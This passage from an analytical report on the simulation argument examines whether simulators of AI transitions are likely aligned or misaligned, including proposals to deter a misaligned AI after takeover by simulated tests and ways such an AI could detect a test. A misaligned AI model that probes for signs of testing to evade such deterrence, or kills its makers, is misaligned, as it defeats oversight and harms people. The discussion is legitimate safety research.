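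Two tests are far fewer than the trillions that Turchin and colleagues suggest. Their figure is for making *every* possible misaligned AI doubt its surroundings, and an aligned civilization can't know in advance which ones to imitate. The number of tests needed also depends on how misaligned AIs make decisions. Several commenters on Matolcsi's post argue that a sensible AI would consider only how many planets it could expect to gain, so one test that offers ten million planets would work as well as a million tests that offer ten each. Matolcsi agrees that this holds for an ideal reasoner but doubts that the first AI to take over will be one. A less careful AI might respond only if simulated AIs vastly outnumber real ones, and splitting the same reward among more tests takes few extra resources.

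The civilization might also have to offer the AI more for leaving people alive, because doing so could slow the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, which is only one part in five billion of the reachable universe.

### Would the AI take the deal?

Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, had already objected to schemes of this kind. He argues that even if a paperclip maximizer thinks it may be in a simulation, it has no good reason to expect the simulators to reward kindness to humans. They might reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. Soares thinks people assume kindness would be rewarded because they want things to turn out all right.

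Matolcsi answers that simulators are more likely to reward kindness than an arbitrary behavior such as making corkscrews. An AI that finds itself on Earth just after a takeover would ask who might simulate such a moment, and a civilization descended from people like us is an obvious candidate. Some people have already written that they would reward kindness, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has promised to reward making corkscrews. This seems enough to show that the two aren't equally likely, but it doesn't show that the promised rewards would be large compared with those for everything else simulators might want.

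Soares also expects the AI to recognize reality when it gets there, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation. It could check whether the stock market reacts realistically to superintelligent trades, or solve problems that take enormous computation. This is a good objection to a test that present-day humans might run, but a weaker one to a test run by a civilization with galaxies of computers. The AI also fails Matolcsi's test if it delays its decision in order to investigate. A related proposal, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, would even delete evidence of the outside world from the simulated creatures' mathematics and logic.

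Soares also objects that a sensible AI ignores threats, since agents that give in to threats attract more of them. This counts against Nelson's version, which cuts off the AI's reward. It mostly doesn't apply to Matolcsi's basic version, because an AI that refuses the deal is no worse off than if nobody had simulated it.

In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Soares questioned whether anyone would have enough resources for the deal. He argued that if we fail, we will probably have failed by a wide margin, so very few versions of history that began like ours will have gone well. He also argued that the survivors would struggle to tell which doomed civilizations really existed among the far larger number that only could have, and would spread their resources too thinly. He withdrew this second point after a private exchange with Matolcsi. Survivors could watch for an evolved species about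 to launch a misaligned AI and use that species as their sample.

But Soares still thought the simulation was an unnecessary complication. Friendly aliens could introduce themselves to the AI and buy its makers from it, rather than hide and test it. If he is right, aligned civilizations may rescue many doomed species without simulating anyone. Matolcsi replied that simulations would also protect species whose AI eventually learns that no friendly aliens are within reach.

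A civilization might also not keep the promise after surviving. It would give up ten planets for each one it saved, which is a bad deal for anyone who values every planet equally. One commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi expects that a small minority would still feel bound by it, which could be enough to supply the resources for the whole scheme.

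Another commenter pointed out that misaligned AIs might respond with simulations of their own. An AI that has already won could simulate many young AIs like its former self in worlds where nobody rewards kindness, which would make its younger self less confident that it was in a test. The commenter doubted that this would happen, and Matolcsi thought the AI would struggle to devote more resources to simulations than people who badly want to save Earth. But if this arms race did happen, deterrence would lead both aligned civilizations and misaligned AIs to run simulations.

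Even if aligned successors run trillions of tests, we may not be in any of them. Matolcsi would prefer the people in a test to be either unconscious or consenting actors from outside the simulation. The tested AI can't tell whether the humans around it are conscious. Matolcsi therefore takes his own consciousness as some evidence that he isn't in exactly this kind of simulation. The tested AI can't be an actor, and the simulators can't make sure that it has no experiences. If they did, a conscious AI in the real world could work out that it wasn't in a test.

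### The danger of being switched off

Harris argues that advanced civilizations would probably avoid running simulations like Bostrom's to protect themselves. If simulated people run simulations, and the people in those run more, the computer in base reality eventually runs out of capacity. To prevent this, someone closer to base reality might switch off any simulation whose inhabitants start running their own. Nobody can be sure they live in base reality, so anyone who wants to survive has a reason not to run such simulations.

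Harris distinguishes this risk from the risks humans already take with their survival. On Harris's account, climate change and nuclear weapons are collective action problems, in which each country gains by doing what harms everyone, whereas any civilization can reduce this risk on its own by not running such simulations. Harris allows that a civilization may have strategic reasons to run complex simulations, such as gathering intelligence, but thinks that simulations that use fewer resources and contain no conscious people would probably be enough.

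The argument is stronger against simulating a whole civilization indefinitely than against simulating only its AI transition. If simulators stop the run soon after the simulated AI appears, the simulated people can't build simulations of their own. The simulators still risk that their own simulators won't tolerate even one simulation.

A paperclip maximizer can't make paperclips if somebody switches it off, so it has the same reason for caution as an aligned civilization. If both hold back equally, the relative odds of an aligned and a misaligned simulator don't change. A possible exception is Nelson's example of an AI whose goals concern only what exists outside any simulation, since it would have less to fear from the end of a simulated world.

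### The argument from suffering

Ethics may restrain aligned successors without restraining misaligned ones. Matolcsi's proposal contains a small example. Its simulators must never create anyone who won't eventually be glad to exist. A real misaligned AI that was constantly miserable and could never be glad of its existence could therefore conclude that it wasn't in a test, and kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this because he thinks the rule matters more than covering an unlikely case.

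Turchin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to us. Our world contains terrible suffering, such as children dying of cancer. Benevolent AIs mostly won't create worlds like this. So if somebody created ours, it was probably an AI that is indifferent to suffering or worse.

They add that the refusal of benevolent AIs would also make it less likely that we are simulated at all, perhaps lowering the probability from 99.999% to 99.9%. Even this small drop would mean that about 99 in every 100 simulations never happen. Real worlds contain suffering too, so our suffering is evidence for base reality as well as for an indifferent simulator.

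Suppose we are simulated and, before considering suffering, we think our simulator is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If aligned simulators are a tenth as likely as misaligned ones to run a world like ours, the odds become 1 to 10, and the probability that our simulator is aligned falls from 50% to about 9%.

We can only guess at that ratio. It depends on how many aligned simulators would refuse to run a world like ours, and there are several reasons they might be willing to run one.

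The world may contain less suffering than it appears to, since many apparent people may not be conscious. In the discussion of *Our Reality*, one commenter suggested that simulators might run our world to study philosophy. A second commenter called such simulators cruel, and the first replied that the suffering might be mostly fake. The second, who had chronic pain, answered that the whole Andromeda galaxy might be fake but that at least some suffering was real. The first apologetically pointed out that nobody else could verify this.

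If other people's experiences are in doubt, you can only be sure of your own suffering. So the argument should persuade someone who has been in agony more than someone who has mostly been content. But an aligned simulator that avoids causing suffering by leaving out experiences also creates fewer conscious people, and you know that you are conscious. This reply helps mainly if the simulator gives experiences to people whose lives go well. Another commenter suggests that the people who directly shape AI mostly have good lives, so an aligned AI might simulate them in full and fake most of the misery elsewhere.

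Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI could also switch off a person's experiences whenever pain passed some threshold, and leave them with a false memory of it. Nobody could rule this out by remembering past pain, though a person in agony right now would know that the AI hadn't switched theirs off. But if a simulator can reproduce how someone behaves in agony without any experience behind it, it can presumably do the same for their ordinary behavior. A simulator that only wants to study or deter would then have no need for conscious people. The reply makes most sense for resurrections, where the experiences matter for their own sake.

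Some aligned AIs might even create more worlds like ours in order to relieve suffering. Miller and Turchin discuss the idea of running many simulations in which intense suffering soon ends. Anyone in agony, including a real person in the past, could then expect to be in one of these simulations and to get relief. Turchin and colleagues doubt that such schemes are feasible or desirable. If an AI carried one out, painful worlds would be evidence for a benevolent simulator.

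Simulators could instead compensate people afterwards. Matolcsi would give everyone in a test an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered badly were glad to have lived. Using Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's computing power, his planet-sized computer could run a million years of afterlife for eight billion people in about a fortieth of a second. But Matolcsi notes that not everybody believes later happiness can make up for every harm. A civilization that thinks some suffering is beyond compensation would still refuse to run the test. We can't check for an afterlife from here, so we can't tell whether we would be compensated.

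An aligned civilization might also allow a simulation that prevents something worse. The commenter who proposed the philosophy motive thinks our suffering might be acceptable if it saved the simulators from a disaster caused by their own moral blind spots. Deterrence is a clearer case. In the earlier example, 100 tests protect 650 real worlds. If the tests had to contain conscious people who live ordinary lives, many moral views would accept that, but they would be much less likely to accept a trillion tests for the same 650 worlds. So this justification works best when the simulators need few simulations, and then it adds few people to the count.

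Finally, the makers may consider all of this permissible because they believe existence is usually good despite periods of suffering, or because they care only about their own species. Aliens could also simulate us, so our descendants' ethical objections wouldn't rule out our being simulated.

I find this reply the most convincing, because we are asking who runs the most simulations like ours, and a few permissive civilizations could run most of the aligned successors' simulations. Suppose nine in ten aligned successors refuse on principle to run painful worlds, and the tenth runs as many as a typical misaligned AI. The ratio is then 1/10. If the tenth runs ten times as many, perhaps because it takes deterrence seriously and doesn't mind using conscious people, the ratio goes back to 1 and suffering is no evidence about whether our simulator is aligned.

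## Is the simulator more likely to be aligned or misaligned?

Aligned and misaligned successors both have reasons to simulate AI transitions, so which kind is more likely to be the simulator depends on how many simulations each runs. Bostrom's formula groups all simulators together, but the model below separates the two kinds. The model is an unpublished illustration made for this report, and its round numbers are not estimates.

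### The odds

Suppose $R$ real transitions take place. A share $q$ of them leave an aligned successor, and each of those runs $a$ transition simulations on average, which makes $qRa$ simulations. A share $m$ leave a misaligned successor, and each of those runs $b$ on average, which makes $mRb$. Now pick one of these simulations at random. The odds that its simulator is aligned rather than misaligned are

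$$\frac{qRa}{mRb} = \frac{q}{m} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

The first factor is the ratio of aligned to misaligned successors. The second is the average number of simulations an aligned successor runs, divided by the average number a misaligned successor runs. $R$ cancels, so the number of civilizations doesn't affect the odds. Transitions that leave no successor produce no simulations, so $x$ doesn't appear either. The probability that the simulator is aligned is $qa/(qa + mb)$.

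The formula counts simulations, but someone inside a simulation should count people with experiences. If aligned successors give experiences to everyone they simulate and misaligned ones to only one person in ten, each misaligned simulation should count for a tenth as much as an aligned one. We should also account for what we observe, for example by having $a$ and $b$ cover only simulations with about as much suffering as ours.

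### Three cases

Let $q = 0.2$, $m = 0.6$ and $x = 0.2$. Then out of 1,000 real transitions, 200 leave an aligned successor, 600 leave a misaligned one and 200 leave none.

| $a$ | $b$ | Simulations by aligned successors | Simulations by misaligned successors | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 600,000 | about 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 200,000 | 6,000 | about 97% |

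When aligned and misaligned successors run equally many simulations on average, the aligned share of simulations equals the aligned share of successors, 200 out of 800. The other two rows keep the same 1,000 transitions and endings but change how many simulations each kind of successor runs. As a result, someone in a simulation should be nearly sure that the simulator is misaligned in one row and aligned in the other. The two kinds of simulator are equally likely when $qa = mb$, or $a/b = m/q$, which is 3 here. If an average aligned successor runs more than three times as many simulations as an average misaligned one, the simulator is probably aligned.

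Disagreements about how AI transitions end matter less when $a/b$ is far from 1. Suppose $x$ is 0.2 and $q$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, which covers both fairly pessimistic and fairly optimistic views. If $a = b$, the aligned share ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%. But if $a/b$ is 1/100, the share is only about 7% even when $q$ is 0.7, and if $a/b$ is 100, it is about 93% even when $q$ is 0.1.

For someone much more pessimistic, $q/m$ could still matter more. If one transition in a million ends in alignment and 80% end in misalignment, the break-even value of $a/b$ is about 800,000. The ratio could be that high, but this would need a specific explanation, such as a large programme of deterrence.

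### How far apart could $a$ and $b$ be?

Nobody has measured either number or observed a successor of either kind. Turchin and colleagues have guessed how many simulations each purpose would take, which gives at least a sense of the range.

Suppose an aligned successor runs one simulation to bring back the dead and four to find out what its makers valued, so $a = 5$. A misaligned successor simulates its makers 1,000 times to outwit them, so $b = 1{,}000$. With the shares used above, the probability that the simulator is aligned is about 0.2%. Now suppose aligned successors also run a trillion simulations each to deter misaligned AIs. The probability that the simulator is *misaligned* falls to about three in a billion. With these numbers, the answer depends on whether aligned successors run the deterrence simulations, which may never happen, and on whether those simulations involve conscious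 humans, which they may not.

Purposes that aligned and misaligned simulators share move $a/b$ towards 1. Rival-mapping is one, and Turchin and colleagues mention others. A self-improving AI might test new versions of itself in simulated transitions before using them for anything real. If it still learns from data, as neural networks do, it might also simulate a world to generate training data, though a few runs could supply plenty. If we add 10,000 runs for shared purposes to each side of the example without deterrence, $a$ becomes 10,005 and $b$ becomes 11,000. The aligned share then rises from 0.2% to about 23%, close to the 25% we get when $a = b$. But shared purposes bring $a/b$ close to 1 only if they account for most of the simulations, so the same 10,000 runs would make almost no difference next to a trillion deterrence tests.

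### A few prolific simulators

Because $a$ and $b$ are averages, they may not describe a typical successor. Suppose 199 of the 200 aligned successors never simulate anyone, and the last runs two million transition simulations. Then $a$ is 10,000. If each of the 600 misaligned successors runs 1,000 simulations, they run 600,000 in total, and the one aligned successor runs about 77% of all simulations. Most simulated people would then have an aligned simulator, even though every misaligned successor simulates people and only one aligned successor does.

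So arguments about what aligned or misaligned AIs *usually* want are rather weak here, as they were for ethical objections to painful worlds.

*Our Reality* points out that a paperclip maximizer could have thousands of galaxies to run simulations with. This would make a misaligned simulator more likely only if aligned successors controlled fewer resources or spent a smaller share of them on simulations. If the number of simulations scales with territory, the largest grabby civilizations in the model of Hanson and colleagues run 300 times as many as the smallest, but we don't know whether aligned or misaligned successors tend to become the largest.

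A commenter on the same post objects that paperclip maximizers are a very small subset of the parties who might want to know what happens to worlds like ours. That is a good reason not to assume we know who the simulator is. But the odds that a given party is simulating us depend on how many simulations it runs, and one party obsessed with mapping these outcomes could run more than a million mildly curious civilizations combined.

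Nesting could also produce very large numbers of simulations. In an example from Turchin and colleagues, a 23rd-century civilization runs thousands of simulations of the 22nd century, each of which runs thousands of the 21st, making millions of simulated 21st-century worlds in total. A successor that tolerates nesting may therefore host far more transition simulations than one that stops every run early. If $a$ and $b$ include the nested simulations, the odds formula describes the successor in base reality, whose computer runs everything, rather than the AI one level above us, which may be of the other type.

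### One simulation can serve several purposes

So far we have added up the simulations needed for each purpose as though every simulator worked alone. The short forum post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* gives a reason to doubt that they do. Someone who simulates Earth for entertainment also learns who holds power after the AI transition, what they value and whether they would trade. The entertainer could sell this information to neighbouring civilizations interested in acausal trade, which would then run fewer simulations themselves.

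If this is right, cooperation reduces the number of simulations that aligned successors run. If ten neighbouring aligned successors each want results from a million runs and trust one another, they can share one million runs instead of doing ten million. If misaligned successors don't trust anyone else's results and each runs its own million, $a/b$ is 1/10 and the aligned share falls from 25% to about 3%, even though the aligned successors are just as curious. But AIs with incompatible goals may also find ways to verify one another's results, in which case they would share too and the ratio would go back to 1.

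Two commenters on the post questioned how much sharing there would be. One pointed out that people produce information useful to others far more often than they sell it. The other doubted that we know enough about decision theory to say that acausal trade happens at all, and added that our simulators may not accept a decision theory that recommends it. A third participant thought that several decision theories support some form of acausal trade, so it requires only that some powerful civilizations accept one of them.

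The replies also raise a free-rider problem. There are too many civilizations for any one to simulate them all, so each can only simulate a sample and base its trades on the statistics. A civilization could then benefit from what others give to civilizations like it without simulating or giving anything itself, and if enough of them do this, trade collapses. The suggested solution is for every civilization to simulate, say, a million others and be generous only to those it sees being generous in turn. Each is then simulated about a million times on average, however many there are.

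If everyone joined this arrangement, $a$ and $b$ would both be a million and the aligned share would be 25%. If successors of one kind mostly free-ride, the other kind runs most of the simulations. Either kind could be the free-riders, because a misaligned AI could reliably keep its bargains and an aligned successor could be as unreliable as its makers.

### Some published guesses

Few people have put numbers on how common these simulations are. The commenter who expects simulations for acausal trade is an exception, and gives these figures:

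- Simulations for science and trade have more than 1/100,000 of all measure.
- Perhaps half of that belongs to simulations set roughly where we are, with an AI transition apparently close and our decisions affecting how it goes.
- Simulations that a civilization runs of its own AI transition, as history, might have less than one part in a trillion.

A mind's measure is the weight you give it when you work out where you are likely to find yourself. If the universe is finite and every mind counts equally, a group's measure is its share of all minds. In an infinite universe, simple counting doesn't work, so we need another way to assign weights.

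On these figures, science and trade simulations set near an AI transition have about 1/200,000 of all measure. Most of the rest could belong to minds in very different situations from ours, such as those living long after a transition. So we should compare the 1/200,000 with the measure of *real* people in our position, which could be much smaller.

The figures group simulations by purpose, not by the simulator's values, so they don't give us $a/b$ directly. They are also totals, so they already reflect how many successors of each kind exist. Taken at face value, science and trade simulations near a transition outweigh historical ones by five million to one. If misaligned successors ran all the science and trade simulations and aligned successors ran all the historical ones, the ratio of $qa$ to $mb$ would be one to five million. If there were also three misaligned successors for every aligned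 one, $a/b$ would be about one to 1.7 million.

But aligned successors also have reasons to do science and trade. If an average aligned successor does as much of both as an average misaligned one, $a/b$ is almost exactly 1, and historical simulations raise it by less than one part in a million. So the figures are compatible with an aligned share of 25% and with one of practically zero. They do suggest that, if the commenter is right, nostalgia and an interest in history matter far less than which kind of successor does more science and trade.

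The commenter has very little confidence in the first figure and says the probabilities are much closer together than the ratios imply, because the whole model may be wrong. Suppose, for example, that you are 90% sure of a model in which science and trade simulations outnumber historical ones by five million to one, and 10% sure of a model in which they are equally common. If you are in one of these simulations, the chance that it is historical is about 5%, nearly all of it from the second model. Nobody is certain enough of the first model to keep that chance near one in five million.

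### Does every simulation count equally?

Turchin and colleagues discuss an argument that a mind's measure depends on the energy its computation uses. A computer with thick enough circuits could be sliced lengthwise into two thinner computers, each running the same mind on half the energy. Slicing it would double the number of minds without changing anything about their experiences, but the total would stay the same if we weighted minds by energy. Turchin and colleagues accept that each simulation would then count for less than a biological brain, but large numbers could make up for it. A billion simulated minds that each used a millionth of a brain's energy would together count a thousand times as much as one brain.

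On this view, a simulation counts for less if it uses less energy. The paperclip maximizer in *Our Reality* economizes wherever it can, so if it runs 100 times as many simulations as an aligned successor on a hundredth of the energy each, the two get equal total weight. Turchin and colleagues add that an AI might run high-energy simulations to gain measure, for instance to bring back the dead or to protect people from suffering elsewhere. Those are mostly aligned motives, so weighting by energy would probably raise the effective value of $a/b$.

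The slicing example does show that counting minds is harder than it looks, but it is less clear that we should count energy instead. An old computer that wastes most of its electricity as heat would seem to give its inhabitants no more experience than an efficient one running the same program. We could count only the energy the computation strictly needs, but then deliberately wasting energy would no longer increase a simulation's measure.

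### Reasoning without knowing $a/b$

Suppose you think the second and third rows of the table are equally likely to be true, so either $a = 10$ and $b = 1{,}000$, or the other way round. Whether this symmetrical uncertainty gives you the same 25% as when $a = b$ depends on how you reason about being an observer.

Under SSA, with everyone who seems to live near an AI transition as your reference class, being simulated is barely evidence about whether aligned or misaligned successors run more simulations, because nearly everyone is simulated in both cases. You therefore average the shares of simulations run by aligned successors in the two cases, 0.3% and 97%, which gives about a 49% chance that your simulator is aligned. SIA gives more weight to the case with more people in your position. Per 1,000 real transitions, there are 602,000 simulations if misaligned successors run more of them and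 206,000 if aligned successors do. Aligned successors run 202,000 of the combined 808,000, so the chance under SIA is 25%.

The two methods disagree much more when there is a small chance of a huge number of simulations. Suppose you are 99% sure that $a$ and $b$ are both 1,000, but you leave a 1% chance that aligned successors run a trillion deterrence simulations each, all with conscious people in them. Under SSA, this raises the aligned share from 25% to about 26%. Under SIA, you become almost certain that the simulator is aligned, because nearly all the people you might be exist only if the 1% possibility is true. This is the presumptuous philosopher problem again, and a similar chance that misaligned AIs run a quadrillion each would make you almost certain that the simulator is misaligned. The answer under SIA therefore depends on which kind of successor could have a reason to run the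 most simulations, however improbable that reason is, and this is even harder to judge than what an average successor would do.

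## Does being simulated suggest that alignment usually succeeds?

The odds formula for the simulator's type takes the endings of real transitions as given. We can also reason in the other direction and ask what we could infer about those endings if we were in a transition simulation.

### Somebody survived

If somebody built our simulation on purpose, at least one civilization or AI in base reality lasted long enough to build it. So at least one real transition left a successor, and $x$ is less than 1.

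The conclusion that somebody survived is very weak, because it holds whether successors are rare or common. Suppose that only one of a million real transitions leaves a successor, and that successor runs a billion simulations of transitions. Now suppose instead that all million leave a successor, and each successor runs a thousand simulations. Both universes contain a billion simulated transitions, and the people in them can infer equally well that somebody survived.

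The inference also depends on the simulation being deliberate. Turchin and colleagues mention a simulation without a creator, like a random book in a library that contains every possible book. Such a simulation wouldn't show that anyone had survived an AI transition.

Being simulated wouldn't show that a civilization like ours came through its AI transition well, because an AI that kills its makers can still run simulations, as we saw with the extinction option. The forum post *How does AI risk affect the simulation hypothesis* suggests that such an AI might simulate its makers out of curiosity or because it regards them as a kind of ancestor, and compares the result to a digital zoo. The existence of a simulator therefore shows only that $q + m$ is above zero, and doesn't help us divide the total between $q$ and $m$.

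Being in a deliberate simulation would count against the view that human extinction is inevitable. Turchin and colleagues observe that if it were inevitable, its cause would have to apply very widely, so other civilizations would probably be doomed too. A deliberate simulation would mean that someone got far enough to build it, so no cause stops everyone.

We might also be able to learn whether $q + m$ is large or small, but two arguments that both rely on SIA lead to very different conclusions.

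### The SIA doomsday argument

Astronomers see no sign of civilizations spreading through space. Let $p_{develops}$ be the chance that a star produces a civilization at our level of technology, and $p_{expands}$ the chance that such a civilization goes on to colonize other galaxies. The product of the two must be very small, or we would probably see an expanding civilization. But we can't tell from this which of them is small. Civilizations like ours may be extremely rare, or they may be common and nearly always fail to expand.

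Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that SIA strongly favours the second explanation. The observable universe contains about 10^22 stars. Suppose we have two theories, and both predict about one expanding civilization among all those stars:

| | $p_{develops}$ | $p_{expands}$ | Civilizations at our stage | Expanding civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 10^-22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
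| Late filter | 10^-12 | 10^-10 | 10 billion | 1 |

The late-filter theory implies ten billion times as many people in our position, so SIA multiplies its odds by ten billion. Even if you started by thinking the early filter was a billion times more likely, you would end up favouring the late filter by ten to one. You would then expect our civilization to fail.

Xu shows how strong the effect is when you are unsure about the numbers. Suppose the product has to be about 10^-10, and you consider every order of magnitude for $p_{develops}$ between 10^-10 and 1 equally likely. Applying SIA raises your probability that $p_{develops}$ is above 0.1 from 10% to 90%, so you become 90% sure that fewer than one civilization in a billion expands. Xu adds that this simple version overstates the effect, because such a high value of $p_{develops}$ would put other civilizations close enough for us to notice.

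Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, use a more careful model. Civilizations appear at random places in the universe, and a share $p$ of them expand in all directions at speed $v$. If $r$ is the rate at which civilizations at our stage appear in empty space, the number that find themselves in our position at our date is proportional to

$$r \, e^{-r p v^3 k}$$

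where $k$ is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The exponential is the share of space that nobody has colonized yet. Raising $r$ produces more civilizations like ours until the expanding ones take up too much room. If $p$ is ten times smaller, $r$ can be ten times larger before this happens, so there can be ten times as many civilizations like ours.

Olson and Ord are almost completely uncertain about $r$, so they treat every order of magnitude over a huge range as equally likely. Under this assumption, applying SIA means dividing your credence in each value of $p$ by $p$ and your credence in each speed $v$ by $v^3$, then rescaling so that your credences add up to 1. If you start with equal credence that half of all civilizations expand and that one in twenty do, you end up about 91% sure of one in twenty.

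The effect on speed is larger. In Olson and Ord's example, two equally convincing lectures leave you undecided between a maximum practical speed of a tenth of the speed of light and nine tenths. SIA favours the slower speed by 9³, or 729 to 1. Olson and Ord regard this as a test of their reasoning, because if very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, we should also doubt the gloomy prediction about expansion.

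Olson and Ord show that if $p$ is the product of the chances of clearing several independent hurdles, SIA makes you more pessimistic about each one. You become less confident that civilizations survive until they have the technology to expand, and also less confident that survivors use it. So the pessimism isn't confined to harmless reasons for failing to expand, such as not wanting to. Searching the sky and finding nobody doesn't reverse this update. Successfully expanding would, because the chance of doing so is $p$, which exactly cancels the division by $p$, but by then we would no longer need the forecast.

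The forum post *SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's original argument leaves out time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and what we can infer from an empty sky depends on how long others have had to fill it. The objection is fair against the simplest version of the argument, but Olson and Ord's model includes our date and finds that it doesn't affect the result as long as the range of possible values for $r$ is wide enough.

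### Failing to expand is different from failing at alignment

If we accept the doomsday argument, most civilizations never colonize other galaxies. A misaligned AI filling its part of the universe with paperclips would also count as colonization, so this isn't bad news about alignment. *SIA says AI is no big threat*, a companion to Grace's argument, concludes that we are less likely than we thought to colonize space, whether peacefully or horribly through an unfriendly AI.

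In our terms, the argument mainly raises $x$, and also raises the share of successors of either kind that stay at home. It lowers the shares of expanding aligned and expanding misaligned successors, and gives no reason to lower one more than the other.

Lewis supposes that only one planet in a googol (10^100) produces intelligent life, but that one intelligent species in ten gets safely through an intelligence explosion. The sky would look equally empty if nine in ten did, so we can't infer the success rate from the empty sky.

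### Xu's reply

Grace's argument counts only people who live on real planets. Xu's post, which is based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, asks what happens when we also count people in simulations. The reply goes like this:

1. SIA favours worlds with more people in our apparent position, and simulated people can be in that position too.
2. A civilization that colonizes many galaxies could simulate far more such people than would ever live on real planets.
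3. If civilizations nearly always fail to expand, there are very few of these simulations.
4. SIA therefore favours worlds in which somebody expands and simulates people like us, and it does so much more strongly than it favours worlds with many failed civilizations.

Xu supposes that an expanding civilization would simulate a trillion times as many people in our apparent position, per galaxy, as the doomsday scenario contains. If the doomsday scenario has 10 billion such people in a galaxy, the expanding civilization simulates 10^22. SIA then multiplies the odds of expansion with simulations, relative to doomsday, by a trillion. Someone who initially gave that scenario a one-in-a-billion chance should now favour it by about a thousand to one.

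If you doubt that simulating people is feasible, or that simulated people would be conscious, SIA still lets a small chance that you are wrong outweigh everything else, as before. Anyone who uses SIA to argue for a late filter has already accepted this kind of reasoning, and Xu sees no consistent way to reject it for simulations. The post doesn't endorse SIA.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had already made much the same point in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They add that the doomsday argument depends on our old, empty galaxy being an accurate picture of base reality. If we are simulated, space outside the simulation may not be empty, and we lose our reason for thinking that $p_{develops} \times p_{expands}$ is tiny.

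### Why failures hardly affect the number of simulations

SIA doesn't imply that civilizations usually expand, because the number of simulations depends on how much of the universe civilizations colonize. Once they have colonized nearly all of it, additional civilizations have to share the same resources.

We can divide the universe into regions, each about as large as one civilization could ever colonize. If expanding civilizations appear at random, with an average of $\lambda$ per region, the share of regions that contain at least one is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$.

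| Civilizations at our stage per region | Share that expand | Expanding civilizations per region | Regions colonized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | practically 100% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | about 1% |

Half of all civilizations expand in the first row and 99.9% fail in the second, but the same number of regions get colonized in both. If colonizers devote the same share of their resources to simulations, the two universes contain the same number of simulated people. The third row has a thousand times as many colonizers as the second but almost no more simulations. Its extra civilizations add real people, but ten million civilizations of ten billion people each add only 10^17, compared with 10^22 simulated people in every galaxy.

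SIA makes the universe in the last row, where 99% of regions stay empty, about a hundred times less likely relative to each of the others, but it barely distinguishes among the first three. Xu therefore concludes that SIA has no strong implications for how often real civilizations fail, as long as enough of them succeed to fill the universe.

If survivors fill whatever space is available, each has more room when there are fewer of them, so $a$ and $b$, the average numbers of simulations per successor, rise with $x$. Suppose one universe has $x = 0$ and another has $x = 0.9$, with the same ratio of aligned to misaligned successors. If each successor runs ten simulations regardless of its territory, the first universe has ten times as many simulations, and SIA favours it by ten to one. If the number instead depends on territory and both universes are full, SIA favours neither.

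Someone who is certain that they live in base reality can't use Xu's reply. They leave simulated people out of the count, so Grace's argument applies again.

### "An intergalactic human civilization"

Xu concludes that, according to SIA, we are in a simulation run by an "intergalactic human civilization". The argument supports "intergalactic", because simulating so many people requires a lot of resources, but it doesn't support "human" if that word implies that human values survived.

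Every step of the argument works equally well for an AI that killed its makers. If misaligned AIs are responsible for nine tenths of all expansion, $p_{expands}$ is the same and the same regions get colonized. As long as those AIs run as many simulations as other colonizers would, SIA still favours this universe by a trillion to one over a universe full of civilizations that fail to expand.

One could defend the phrase by arguing that people who descend from a species like ours would be especially interested in simulating it. This may be true, but it amounts to claiming that $a$ is larger than $b$, and whether being simulated is evidence about alignment depends on that claim.

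### Two possible base realities

Suppose you consider two possible base realities equally likely before taking into account that you are simulated. Each contains 1,000 real transitions, all of which leave a successor, so $x = 0$. Alignment is usual in one ($q = 0.8$, $m = 0.2$) and rare in the other ($q = 0.2$, $m = 0.8$). Every transition, real or simulated, contains the same number of conscious people.

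You now learn that you are in a transition simulation. Under SIA, the odds between the two realities equal the ratio of their numbers of simulated transitions.

| $a$ | $b$ | Simulated transitions if alignment is usual | Simulated transitions if alignment is rare | Chance that alignment is usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 8,200 | 2,800 | about 75% |
| 1 | 10 | 2,800 | 8,200 | about 25% |

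In the second row, if alignment is usual, 800 aligned successors run ten simulations each and 200 misaligned ones run one each, for a total of 8,200 simulations. If alignment is rare, 200 aligned successors run ten each and 800 misaligned ones run one each, for a total of 2,800. The chance that alignment is usual is therefore 8,200/11,000, or about 75%.

So if aligned successors run more simulations than misaligned ones, being simulated is evidence that alignment usually succeeds. If they run fewer, it is evidence that alignment usually fails, and if they run equally many, it is not evidence either way. If you don't know which kind runs more, the effects cancel. For example, if the second and third rows are equally likely to be correct, adding them gives 11,000 simulated transitions for each reality, and the probability returns to 50%.

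The evidence that alignment is usual is also weaker than the evidence that our own simulator is aligned. In the second row, aligned successors run 10,000 of the 11,000 simulated transitions across the two realities, so we should be 91% sure that our simulator is aligned. But we should be only 75% sure that alignment is usual. Even where alignment is rare, aligned successors run 2,000 of the 2,800 simulations, so an aligned simulator wouldn't be surprising there either.

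Making $a/b$ larger doesn't raise the chance that alignment is usual by much. If aligned successors run a hundred times as many simulations as misaligned ones, that chance is about 79%. If misaligned successors run none, it is exactly 80%, because the first reality has only four times as many aligned successors as the second.

The evidence can be much stronger against more extreme views. If, as before, only aligned successors run simulations, and each runs the same number whether $q$ is 0.8 or one in a million, SIA favours $q = 0.8$ by 800,000 to one. SIA gives the same kind of confidence in the presumptuous philosopher case, and anyone who distrusts it in that case should also distrust it here.

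### The same calculation under SSA

Under SSA, only the *share* of the reference class in our position counts. If the reference class is everyone who lives near an AI transition, real or simulated, then each transition of either kind adds one population to the class.

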